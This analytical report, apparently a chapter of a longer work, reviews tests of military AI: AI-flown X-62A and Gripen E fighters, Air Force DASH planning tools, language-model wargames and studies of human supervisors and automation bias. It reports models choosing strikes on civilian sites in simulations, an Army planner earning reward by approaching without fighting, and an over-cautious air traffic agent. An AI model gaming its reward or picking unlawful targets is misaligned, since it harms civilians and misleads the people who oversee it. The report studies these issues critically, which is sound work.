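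DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme began in 2019 and held the simulated AlphaDogfight contest before moving to a real aircraft, the X-62A. AI agents flew the X-62A on 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. ACE's agents fought within visual range (dogfights), and agents from one of the laboratory's own programmes fought beyond visual range. All the opponents were simulated.

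DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that ACE's agents came from four developers and that a safety pilot was on board. The programme had planned to fly smaller aircraft first but skipped that step, which saved a year or more. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, reported no major problems and "some differences" from the simulations, but gave no details.

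The first fights against a crewed aircraft followed in September 2023. Defense News (2024) reports that the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16 for two weeks, sometimes starting from a disadvantage. The test team increased the danger in steps, having the agents fly defensively, then attack, and then fly nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

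At a briefing covered by The War Zone, Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Air Force Test Pilot School, put the closing speed at 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed, a 2,000-foot gap closes in 1.1 seconds. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the pilots in the X-62A could disengage the AI with a safety switch but never used it during the dogfights. At the closest distances they would hardly have had time to use it, so the gradual build-up probably did more for safety than the switch.

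The agents also had to follow rules that did not apply in the simulated fights, such as limits to stop them from overloading the airframe. The developers added these limits before the first real flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Valpiani, quoted by The Debrief, said that the agents broke none of the training rules that human pilots must follow in practice fights.

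Engineers sometimes revised the flight control software within a day, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, and Kohler counts over 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights. It is unclear how many of the 21 were dogfights. Defense News gives 21 as the total for all flights from December 2022 to September 2023, whereas Air & Space Forces Magazine says all 21 took place before the dogfights. If Defense News is right and the total includes AFRL's 12 flights, at most nine flights remain for the rest of the period, including a round of tests in April.

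As in AlphaDogfight, the agents did not have to find their opponent. The War Zone reports that pods on the two aircraft sent the F-16's position and motion to the X-62A by data link. Hefron pointed out that the data contained some noise, while Valpiani spoke of "perfect state data". An enemy aircraft would not transmit this data, and the X-62A had no sensors that could track another aircraft in every direction. Hefron and Valpiani would not say how often the AI won, citing national security.

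### The Gripen E flights

ACE's agents learned to work the stick, rudder and throttle, but an agent can also fly by giving broader commands. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demonstrates AI for Air-to-Air Tactical Intercepts* (2024) describes an agent that flew an L-29 training jet against a virtual opponent by setting the jet's heading, speed and altitude. Each flight covered eight test cases.

In Sweden, the aircraft maker Saab and the German company Helsing gave an agent called Centaur control of a Gripen E fighter for fights beyond visual range. Centaur flew three times, beginning on 28 May 2025. *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing's Centaur AI* (Felstead, 2025) lists the agent's inputs as the mission plan, the rules of engagement, sensor data and command-and-control tasks. Centaur chose the manoeuvres and told the pilot when to fire simulated missiles. The pilot was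 therefore in the loop for each shot but only on the loop for the flying, and could take back control at any time, according to Helsing (2025).

The third flight, on 3 June, focused on Centaur's performance. Saab (2025) reports that the opponent was a Gripen D with a human pilot, which the Gripen E tracked using sensor data. The testers varied the starting distance and speed, and in some runs they switched off data from the command system. The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) adds that an airborne early warning aircraft gave both sides extra targeting data. Removing outside data was a useful test because an enemy would try to jam it, but Saab did not publish how much difference the removal made.

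Saab used a standard Gripen E for these flights, after eight weeks of integration work. It could use a standard aircraft because the Gripen keeps its frequently updated software completely separate from its flight control system. As in the Simplex architecture, this separation is meant to protect the flight controls from faults in the complex software, but it does not stop Centaur from choosing a bad manoeuvre.

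Centaur learned by fighting itself in simulation. Antoine Bordes of Helsing estimated that it gained about 50 pilot-years of experience in a few hours. That estimate is weak evidence of how hard Centaur is to beat, since the Go program KataGo also trained by playing itself and still lost to adversarial policies. Helsing says Centaur has "human-level capabilities", and Marcus Wandt, a Saab test pilot who flew with it, said it is "not a given" that a pilot would beat an AI-supported opponent. Neither company published the number of wins and losses.

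### Evading simulated missiles

In autumn 2025, a project called Have Remy used the X-62A to test agents that evade missiles. Students at the Test Pilot School worked on it with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced development division, according to Aerospace America. They began with dozens of agents in simplified simulations whose details changed at random between runs, a technique called domain randomisation.

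If the simulated jet's roll rate varies between runs by up to 20 per cent above or below the standard rate, an agent that copes with the whole range should also cope with a real jet that rolls 10 per cent slower than expected. The method does not protect against a real value outside the range, or against an error in something the simulation does not vary.

The best agents moved on to more detailed simulators, and at least five of them flew the aircraft, over about six flights in total. The crew took off, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet and pressed "go". The agent flew until it dodged the missile, was hit or exceeded a safety limit, and then the crew took over. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points, which is about 17 per flight.

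Most of the manoeuvres, such as weaving or rolling upside down and pulling, were familiar to the pilots, but others were not. James Wang, a flight test engineer, recalled an agent that tried to turn left by banking right and pushing, so that the crew floated out of their seats. He described one of his flights as "extremely nauseating". Such a manoeuvre could suit an uncrewed aircraft but would be a poor choice for a jet whose pilot still has tasks to perform.

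Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) reports that the onboard AI detected the missile, but the missile was simulated in software and supplied to the aircraft. The flights therefore tested how a real F-16 responds to an agent's commands. Whether a real missile would have missed depends on how accurately the software modelled it. The participants wanted to know whether behaviour learned in simulation would carry over to the aircraft, and they concluded that it did. They said the hit rate was not the point, since some scenarios made escape impossible.

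When an agent behaved unexpectedly in flight, engineers reproduced the behaviour in simulation, corrected it and sent a new version to the aircraft within hours. AFRL had worked at a similar pace in December 2022, which it attributed to the X-62A's safety trip system, a form of runtime assurance.

Fast updates make the results harder to interpret. The Aviationist (2026) noted that Lockheed Martin's announcement left unclear whether the team had repeatedly retrained and reflown its agents or taken them from training to flight only once. If the agents changed during testing, the 100 test points were split among several versions, leaving few for each.

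### Intercepts with live infrared data

In April 2026, a programme called HAVE HEAT gave the X-62A's agent data from Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod, a sensor on the aircraft that uses infrared to search for and track other aircraft. The agent used this data to fly the X-62A into position against a T-38, a crewed jet. It completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026).

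The agent also locked on to the target by itself. Kohler, speaking for the test wing in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, said human operators had locked on to targets in the earlier dogfights, though The War Zone's 2024 account mentions only the data link. The Gripen E had tracked a crewed aircraft with sensor data ten months before HAVE HEAT, so the autonomous lock was a bigger step for the X-62A than for fighters in general.

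Neither Lockheed Martin nor Kohler, in his account of the programme, reports how many intercepts the team attempted, so the agent's success rate cannot be calculated from its 27 successful intercepts. They also do not report whether the T-38 tried to escape. Intercepting an aircraft on a steady course is mostly a matter of geometry and is much easier than catching one that is turning away.

Neither account of HAVE HEAT explains how the agent judged how far away the T-38 was. The War Zone warned in 2024 that two-dimensional images do not give range or closing speed directly, although software may be able to estimate them. The Air Force is now fitting the X-62A with a radar, which can measure distance, and plans to resume more elaborate tests in early 2027.

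### From one test aircraft to a fleet

The X-62A is the only aircraft of its kind, so it can fly only a limited number of tests. In its VENOM programme, the U.S. Air Force is modifying six ordinary F-16s so that agents can fly them. *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (U.S. Air Force) reports that pilots began flying the jets in June 2026 to check the modifications, and that an agent flew one in July. DARPA (2026) explains that engineers automated the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, and that the pilot can use a switch to change between human and AI control. The announcements show that an ordinary F-16 can be converted, but they do not describe the agent's manoeuvres or give the number of flights, so readers cannot judge from them how well the agent flies.

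DARPA will use the VENOM aircraft in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme (AIR), which covers fights beyond visual range between groups of aircraft. Search, the test pilot, said AIR will study agents that have incomplete information and face concept drift, in which conditions gradually stop matching the training data. Valpiani, who managed AIR until July 2026, acknowledged that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform in war and whether people can trust it.

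An uncrewed aircraft has no safety pilot, so its safety depends on automatic safeguards and people elsewhere. In July 2023, agents trained by machine learning flew an uncrewed XQ-58A for three hours under a multi-layer safety framework, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*. In October 2026, the pilot of an F-22 fighter commanded a YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet built by Anduril. ExecutiveGov reports that the pilot gave broad tactical orders, and the jet's software worked out the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks.

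This arrangement frees the pilot to fly the F-22 but removes them from decisions about the YFQ-44A's individual manoeuvres. Its safety depends partly on whether the software interprets an order as the pilot meant it. ExecutiveGov does not report how many orders the pilot gave, how many the YFQ-44A carried out correctly or how much of its software was learned. The YFQ-44A belongs to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, under which the Air Force plans to have 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032. The Air Force awarded production contracts to Anduril and General Atomics in June 2026, four months before this flight.

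### Few flights and unpublished results

As with the 14 Guardrails tests, a clean record over 21 ACE flights does not rule out a fairly high failure rate. ACE also flew agents from several developers and kept changing the software, so the flights do not measure the reliability of any one version.

Hefron argued that the win-loss record leaves out much of what the team tested, because the aim was to show that agents could fly safely in close combat. An air force also has good reason to keep detailed results secret, since they might help an enemy find its agents' weaknesses. But without those results, outsiders cannot check claims that AI can beat human pilots in the air. The published evidence supports the narrower claim that agents flew aggressive manoeuvres close to a crewed aircraft without breaking the training rules.

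Opponents in these tests were also easier than real enemies. Search pointed out in 2025 that the X-62A had not flown with real-world sensors, in contested environments or against uncooperative adversaries, and that the ACE teams had worked with a fixed set of observations, actions and tasks. HAVE HEAT has since added a real sensor. No published account of the X-62A flights describes jamming, decoys or an opponent who was free to hide, and none of the fighters fired a real weapon.

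### Faults that appear in flight

The strongest argument for flight tests is that a simulator contains only what its developers knew to include. Valpiani said that ACE's flights revealed many deviations from the simulations, even though the agents received their opponent's position by data link. He defended the data link as a way to isolate variables. If an agent with good target data flies badly, the fault must lie in the agent or its model of the aircraft rather than in the sensors.

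Civilian researchers have published a much more detailed example. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a learned policy that steers an interceptor towards another aircraft. In the first flights, the interceptor had trouble keeping its moving target in view. The researchers could not tell whether the policy or the perception system was at fault, so they replaced the target with a virtual one. The policy intercepted it, which showed that the skill had carried over from simulation.

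The flights also revealed mismatches with the training. The policy had trained on 40 to 50 updates per second, but in early flights it received only 10 to 20, so its information was often older than any it had learned to handle. In one run, the throttle dropped as soon as the policy took control and took 0.7 seconds to recover. In three of the six runs against a stationary virtual target, the interceptor flew through the target and then turned hard to find it again. The policy had never trained for flight after an interception, because each simulated engagement ended at that point.

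## Trials of AI planners in command posts

An AI planner in a command post recommends a course of action, a plan of who should do what, when and with which equipment, and people decide whether to carry it out. An agent that flies a fighter, by contrast, sends many commands a second to the aircraft's controls. In 2025 the US Air Force began testing AI planners with its air battle managers, who follow a battle on screens and direct aircraft to targets and threats.

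In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, a battle manager explained that a single strike can require two weapons on separate aircraft, a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link. The battle manager must also consider the weather, the risk to civilians and which forces are available. Another participant said this took about ten minutes per task without AI, and that many tasks arrived at once. The time budget is therefore minutes, compared with seconds for a collision avoidance system.

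### The DASH experiments of 2025

The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions. Each experiment in its DASH series (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) tested software for one of them. Over two weeks in Las Vegas, software teams wrote tools while battle managers tried them out and suggested changes.

DASH 1, in April 2025, covered decisions about what to do with an object on the battlefield, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. Battle managers first worked through a simulated battle with their usual tools, then through a similar one with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that average decision time fell seven-fold. The software produced three times as many valid solutions as people alone and made errors about as often. Because the battle managers used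 the software second, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

DASH 2, held in July, covered the choice of weapon for a given target. According to the US Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people did. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Accuracy was similar to people's. For one company, correcting a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

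Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, was more cautious in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He said the software had produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people had produced three in 16 minutes, but that some of the software's plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, and in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* he gave the example of a plan that chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. Both accounts can be true, because people working under the same pressure also made mistakes.

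The speed figures depend on what is measured. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster. By Claude's numbers, they were 120 times faster at delivering a set of plans and 400 times faster per plan. These figures measure how quickly the software makes recommendations, whereas the seven-fold figure from DASH 1 is for people and software working together. If software takes ten seconds to write a plan and a person takes four minutes to check it, together they are only about four times as fast as a team that needs 16 minutes.

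In DASH 3, in September, people and software each had to produce complete courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting forces. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the software took less than a minute and people about 19 minutes. Ninety-seven per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of people's plans. Henley also quotes Ohlund as saying the tools were "up to 90% faster". Cutting 19 minutes by 90 per cent would leave almost two minutes rather than less than one, so the figures may describe different tools or problems.

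### What the DASH 3 figures measure

Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* reports that the Air Force both ran the experiment and scored the plans. The 97 per cent figure is for the best tool from seven teams, and selecting the top scorer tends to overstate its accuracy. If seven tools each had an 80 per cent chance of producing a valid plan, and the Air Force scored 30 plans from each, the best tool would typically reach about 90 per cent by luck. Henley gives only summary figures, not the number of plans, the scoring rules or the other tools' accuracy, so readers can't tell how much luck contributed.

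The conditions were also hard on the people. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately set problems outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy vessel. Most participants had trained for air operations, and one had no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and people often forgot or misremembered the details. The company behind the best tool had reworked every spreadsheet and translated all the written guidance for its software, which a staff at war might not have time to do.

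The simulation also could not fully represent weather, so organisers announced effects such as airfield closures by hand. This made DASH 3 a poor test of whether the tools had overcome the kind of error that Claude described. The team observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output from the AI.

The results still support the conclusion that, with well-prepared data, software can write mostly valid plans for an unfamiliar problem in about a minute. They do not show that it plans better than an experienced staff working on familiar problems. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If software did each step with 97 per cent accuracy, its errors were independent and nobody caught them, only about two-thirds of the plans would be free of errors.

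The Air Force began linking steps in May 2026, in an experiment called MASH. Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* describes a chain of three tools. The first recommends actions against a target, the second ranks the weapons or other capabilities for each action, and the third adds the support needed to carry it out. One captain said the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and could complete five or six in that time with the software. This comparison comes from one crew after a week of practice. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said the data was still being analyzed. A later DASH experiment changed the rules of engagement during the scenario, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no performance figures for it.

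### AI directions to pilots in flight

*US fighter pilots try taking directions from AI for the first time* (Semafor, 2025) describes an Air Force and Navy test in August 2025. Normally, people on the ground watch the radar and tell pilots where to fly. In the test, pilots consulted Raft AI's "air battle manager" program to confirm that they were on course and to get faster reports of nearby enemy aircraft.

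Raft's chief executive said decisions that once took minutes now took seconds. Semafor does not report how often the directions were right. The pilots still flew the aircraft and could ignore bad advice, but replacing a ground controller with software removes a person who might have noticed a mistake.

### Language models that must answer in time

Some military planners use language models. Thunderforge, a US project that began in 2025, uses them to draft operations plans for large headquarters.

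*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measured how language models balance longer reasoning against answering on time in three games: crossing a busy road, playing Snake, and cooking with a partner who acts independently. The games had token deadlines like Schneider and colleagues', and when a model missed one, a default action, such as continuing straight ahead, replaced its choice.

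One agent reasoned at length and then carried out several moves. It scored an average of 0.92 out of 1 with 32,000 tokens per step, but 0.05 with 4,000. In one game of Snake, it followed an outdated plan into a wall. Another agent used a model that answered without long reasoning. It kept up with the game, but its score fell from 0.89 on easy levels to 0.15 on hard ones.

At 100 tokens per second, generating 4,000 tokens takes 40 seconds and generating 32,000 takes more than five minutes. These times are close to a battle manager's deadlines, although military plans go out of date at very different rates. A plan to strike a bridge may still work an hour later, while a plan to strike a mobile missile launcher may fail as soon as the launcher moves.

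Wen and colleagues also ran the two kinds of model together. While the slower model kept planning, the faster one used the slower model's unfinished reasoning and the latest state of the game to choose an action before the deadline. This combination scored 0.58 with 4,000 tokens per step and 0.50 on the hard levels.

Schneider and colleagues later tested the same arrangement with a small model and much shorter deadlines. When they cut the limit from 400 tokens per step to 50, the arrangement lost 60 per cent of its reward on familiar tasks. A single model trained under gradually shorter deadlines lost 18 per cent, but it lost 31 per cent on a task outside its training, which matters for planners that will face new situations.

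### Legal and moral risk in simulated wars

A fast and tactically sound plan can still be unlawful. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how often language models chose to attack civilian targets in 90 simulated crises. In each crisis, the same model ran six imaginary countries for 14 turns. On each turn, it chose three actions for each country from a list of 30 that ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. Five of the 30 were strikes on civilian sites, such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

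| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 |

Each simulation involved up to 252 choices, so even Llama 3.1 chose civilian strikes only about 1.4 per cent of the time, but one such strike could destroy a hospital. The strikes also became more harmful over time. For strikes on civilian sites and on sites with both civilian and military uses, the average estimated civilian deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. A test that stopped after a few turns would not have shown this increase.

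The death estimates are rough, because each came from three historical attacks. Companies have also replaced all three models, and Drinkall does not claim that the results predict how specially adapted military systems will behave. The simulation waited for the models to answer, so it does not show whether a deadline makes unlawful choices more common.

In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and Zhang (2026) gave 21 commercial models 519 prompts based on the law of war, rules of engagement and US military ethics rules. They found critical gaps in the models' suitability for military use. Such prompts can test whether a model knows a rule, but testing whether it keeps following the rule as a conflict develops requires a longer simulation. *WARBENCH* (2026) warns that most evaluations of military language models still measure tactical success. Scoring plans by enemy casualties or captured territory could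 favour wars of attrition.

### AGAMOTTO and the wrong reward

The Army project AGAMOTTO generates plans for small units by reinforcement learning in a simulator, without a language model. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype in which a squad of about ten soldiers had to destroy an enemy squad in a digital copy of a training village. The reinforcement learning ran on a desktop computer costing $4,000 to $5,000, because a small unit may have no access to a data centre. Corbett set a limit of six hours, roughly the time such a unit has for planning.

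All five versions finished training within four hours, but none achieved the balance of enemy deaths and friendly survival that the mission required. Corbett attributes this to training settling too early on mediocre plans. The published rewards may also have contributed. Destroying the enemy squad earned 5 points, and each decision that brought the soldiers closer to the enemy earned 0.002. Runs lasted up to 5,000 steps, so a squad that made a decision at every step could earn as much as 10 points by moving closer.

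One version averaged 8.20 points without killing an enemy or losing a soldier. Moving closer was the only listed way to earn points without killing anyone. The only version that killed any enemies averaged 2.04 points. This looks like the danger DeMay and colleagues saw in reward shaping.

Corbett now proposes to start training from the unit leader's plan and improve on it, but has not yet tested this. Soldiers in the simulator also cannot take cover in buildings or call for artillery, so even a policy trained with the right rewards might learn a poor plan. A study with human leaders is still to come.

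### Whether more options help a commander

Ohlund argued that a large number of options would let commanders carry out several attacks at once. The tools can also suggest options that people would overlook. A sergeant at DASH 2 told DefenseScoop that he would automatically think of sending a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate something, when a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew.

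An output of 6,000 solutions to 20 problems averages 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to read them, far longer than people took to write their own plans. The DASH 2 tools therefore ranked their recommendations, so the quality of the first few matters much more than the total number. The published figures do not include the accuracy of the top-ranked option.

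Extra options give less protection if they share an error. Ten independent plans, each with a 70 per cent chance of working, would almost certainly include a good one. But if all ten rely on the same forecast of clear skies, cloud could ruin them all. Three plans based on different, stated assumptions would serve a commander better than hundreds of variations on one idea. Time pressure also makes it tempting to accept the first plan on the list, which is a form of automation bias.

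### What tests of agentic command systems should measure

Newer command systems are agentic, meaning they pursue a goal through many steps, choosing their own information sources and tools and sometimes passing work to other agents. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence and present commanders with options. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines whether existing tests can justify confidence in such systems. It reviews 240 published test practices, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and identifies eight assumptions behind them, all of which agentic systems weaken.

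A planner that remembers earlier sessions may behave differently next week, even if nobody has updated its software, so it is an assumption that the system in use is the one testers examined. Repeatable behaviour is also an assumption, because small differences at each step can add up to quite different plans for the same request.

Richard and colleagues therefore recommend testing the whole sequence of steps as well as the final plan. A plan may look sound even though the agent used an outdated map to make it. Testers should also measure how much results vary between runs, define the missions for which the evidence is valid, and build in limits that the software cannot exceed. Once a system is in service, its users should keep monitoring it and set conditions under which old test results are no longer valid.

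They also list eight criteria for effective command:

- the quality of information
- awareness of the situation
- understanding of what it means
- agreement between different parts of the force
- the quality of decisions
- their timeliness
- the coordination of actions
- trust that matches the system's performance

The published DASH results mainly cover timeliness and part of decision quality. Henley reports that operators' trust in the tools grew during DASH 3, but does not report how often they noticed and rejected a bad plan. Without that figure, the growing trust could reflect either good judgement or over-reliance.

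Richard and colleagues based these recommendations on public documents and about a dozen interviews, and did not test a command system themselves. Classified programmes may already follow some of the recommendations. The recommendations do not settle how to show that a person can supervise such a system effectively, because that requires experiments with people.

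## Experiments on people who supervise fast automation

A person who supervises a fast system has to notice that something is wrong, find out what it is, decide whether to overrule the system and then act. In the example of two jets 20 seconds from collision, tracking and the manoeuvre left seven seconds for these steps. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. Experiments have measured how long each step takes and how often people get it wrong, although many participants were drivers or online volunteers, not military crews.

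### Noticing that something is wrong

People who watch for rare events tend to miss more of them as time passes. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces this finding to laboratory studies that Mackworth began publishing in 1948, in which people tried to detect brief targets.

The decline does not necessarily mean that people see less well. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that detections also fall when people want stronger evidence before they respond. Signal detection theory separates the two causes with a measure of sensitivity,

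d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. Suppose a supervisor starts a shift by reporting 90 per cent of real faults and 10 per cent of harmless events. Two hours later, the figures are 75 and 3 per cent. The supervisor now misses more than twice as many faults, but d′ is still about 2.6, so the supervisor has only become more cautious. If false alarms had stayed at 10 per cent, d′ would have fallen to about 2.0. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports an argument that much of the observed decline is caution of this kind, linked to motivation and effort. If that is right, encouraging supervisors to report doubtful cases may help as much as a clearer display.

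An alert can make constant watching unnecessary. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, tested five experienced military drone operators in a simulated control room. The operators took an average of three minutes to notice that a drone had left its planned route, but only five seconds after the designers added an alert. The same five people tried each new version of the display, so they had more practice by then. Practice alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, though, because the time had stayed at three minutes through several earlier versions.

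### Finding out what is wrong

Operators noticed faults much faster than they could explain them. Porat and colleagues found that operators needed an average of 13 minutes to trace a fault to its source. With graphs showing how each reading had changed over time, they took less than five minutes in 95 per cent of cases. However, they could supervise only about 10 drones with the graphs, compared with 15 to 17 without them, because they spent more of their attention on diagnosis.

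Displays can also show what a system is taking into account. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), air traffic controllers commented aloud as they watched two AI agents manage simulated traffic. The display marked the aircraft each agent considered relevant. The controllers saw that one agent was taking into account the risk of a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one, although the difference in speed was only 12 knots. At that rate, a gap of 10 nautical miles would take 50 minutes to close. The display helped them recognise that the agent was over-cautious, but the sessions had no comparison group without the display, so they do not show how much it improved their judgement.

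### Deciding whether to overrule the system

Automation bias can lead a person either to fail to act because the system gave no warning or to follow a wrong recommendation. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries to study how people respond to recommendations. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice that was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer.

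Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers suggest that people who know a little about AI are overconfident in it.

However, these figures include people who sensibly corrected a mistake, and the participants made many mistakes. In practice rounds with no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

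Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials in these rounds, whether the advice was right or wrong, and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background and other differences.

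This is the most direct evidence here about future officers, but it does not prove that their training caused the difference between them and the civilians. People were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the cadets took the test three years after the civilians. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct during practice compared with the civilians' 52 per cent.

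The study found no significant difference between cadets, who refused correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, and civilians, who refused it in 45.1 per cent. This null result is hard to interpret. The numbers of trials (516 and 1,592) are about what one would expect if the researchers had counted every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the participant already agreed with the AI. A participant who was right from the start and kept the same answer would then count as refusing correct advice.

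Kahn and colleagues also described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still undergoing tests. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still undergoing tests. The civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate under both descriptions (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to either group. The advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so heeding the description could not make the cadets more accurate. In service, it would help only if the description matched the system's real performance.

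### Time pressure and the choice of participants

*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, used a missile-planning task to test the hypothesis that people rely more on automation when they are in a hurry. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, reports that people under time pressure relied more on automation in some studies and less in others. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds. But those rounds varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the result does not isolate the effect of time.

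The choice of participants may affect automation bias more than time pressure does. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Five of the nine that did used online workers, who had no stake in the task and were paid to finish quickly. When studies of experts doing familiar work did find bias, it was much weaker. Experiments on non-experts may therefore overstate how readily a trained crew would accept bad advice.

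CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. Reliable systems may also make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

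A more accurate system can be safer overall even if its supervisor catches a smaller share of its errors. If a system is wrong 5 per cent of the time and its supervisor catches 80 per cent of the errors, 1 per cent of its actions are uncorrected errors. If a better system is wrong 1 per cent of the time and its supervisor catches only 50 per cent of the errors, 0.5 per cent are. But the supervisor contributes less to the safety of the better system, so a regulator should not assume that the old catch rate applies.

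### Taking back control

Most of the detailed evidence on taking back control comes from cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they cannot handle. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on the subject. One analysis of 520 cases found that drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to begin steering or braking deliberately after a request to take over. Averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A minority of drivers are much slower than the rest, so a time budget based on the average would be too short for them.

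After drivers start to steer, they still need time to regain control. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press a button to take over, then another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the car. Visibility and the gap to the car in front did not significantly affect the time taken to press the button. The two averages total 7.01 seconds, which is all the time available for a decision in the example of the two jets.

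Liang and colleagues report that studies commonly give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over, but that this may not be enough for most drivers in real conditions. The studies they reviewed recommend between 5 and 15 seconds. A much longer warning is not always better, because drivers may take an early request for a false alarm.

*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two cars that issued takeover requests only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving their lane. A driver who waited for the request and reacted in 2.72 seconds would start steering more than two seconds after the car left its lane.

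Unlike most drivers, pilots train for emergencies, so these times do not transfer directly to aircraft. But the Boston radar records described earlier show that pilots also often respond more slowly than designers assume.

### When the veto window is too short

Even a supervisor with good judgement adds little if there is too little time to finish checking. Suppose a defensive system proposes 100 actions, two of them wrong, and allows seven seconds to check each. The supervisor finishes in time in only 20 per cent of cases. In those cases, the supervisor recognises 80 per cent of wrong actions but also rejects 5 per cent of right ones.

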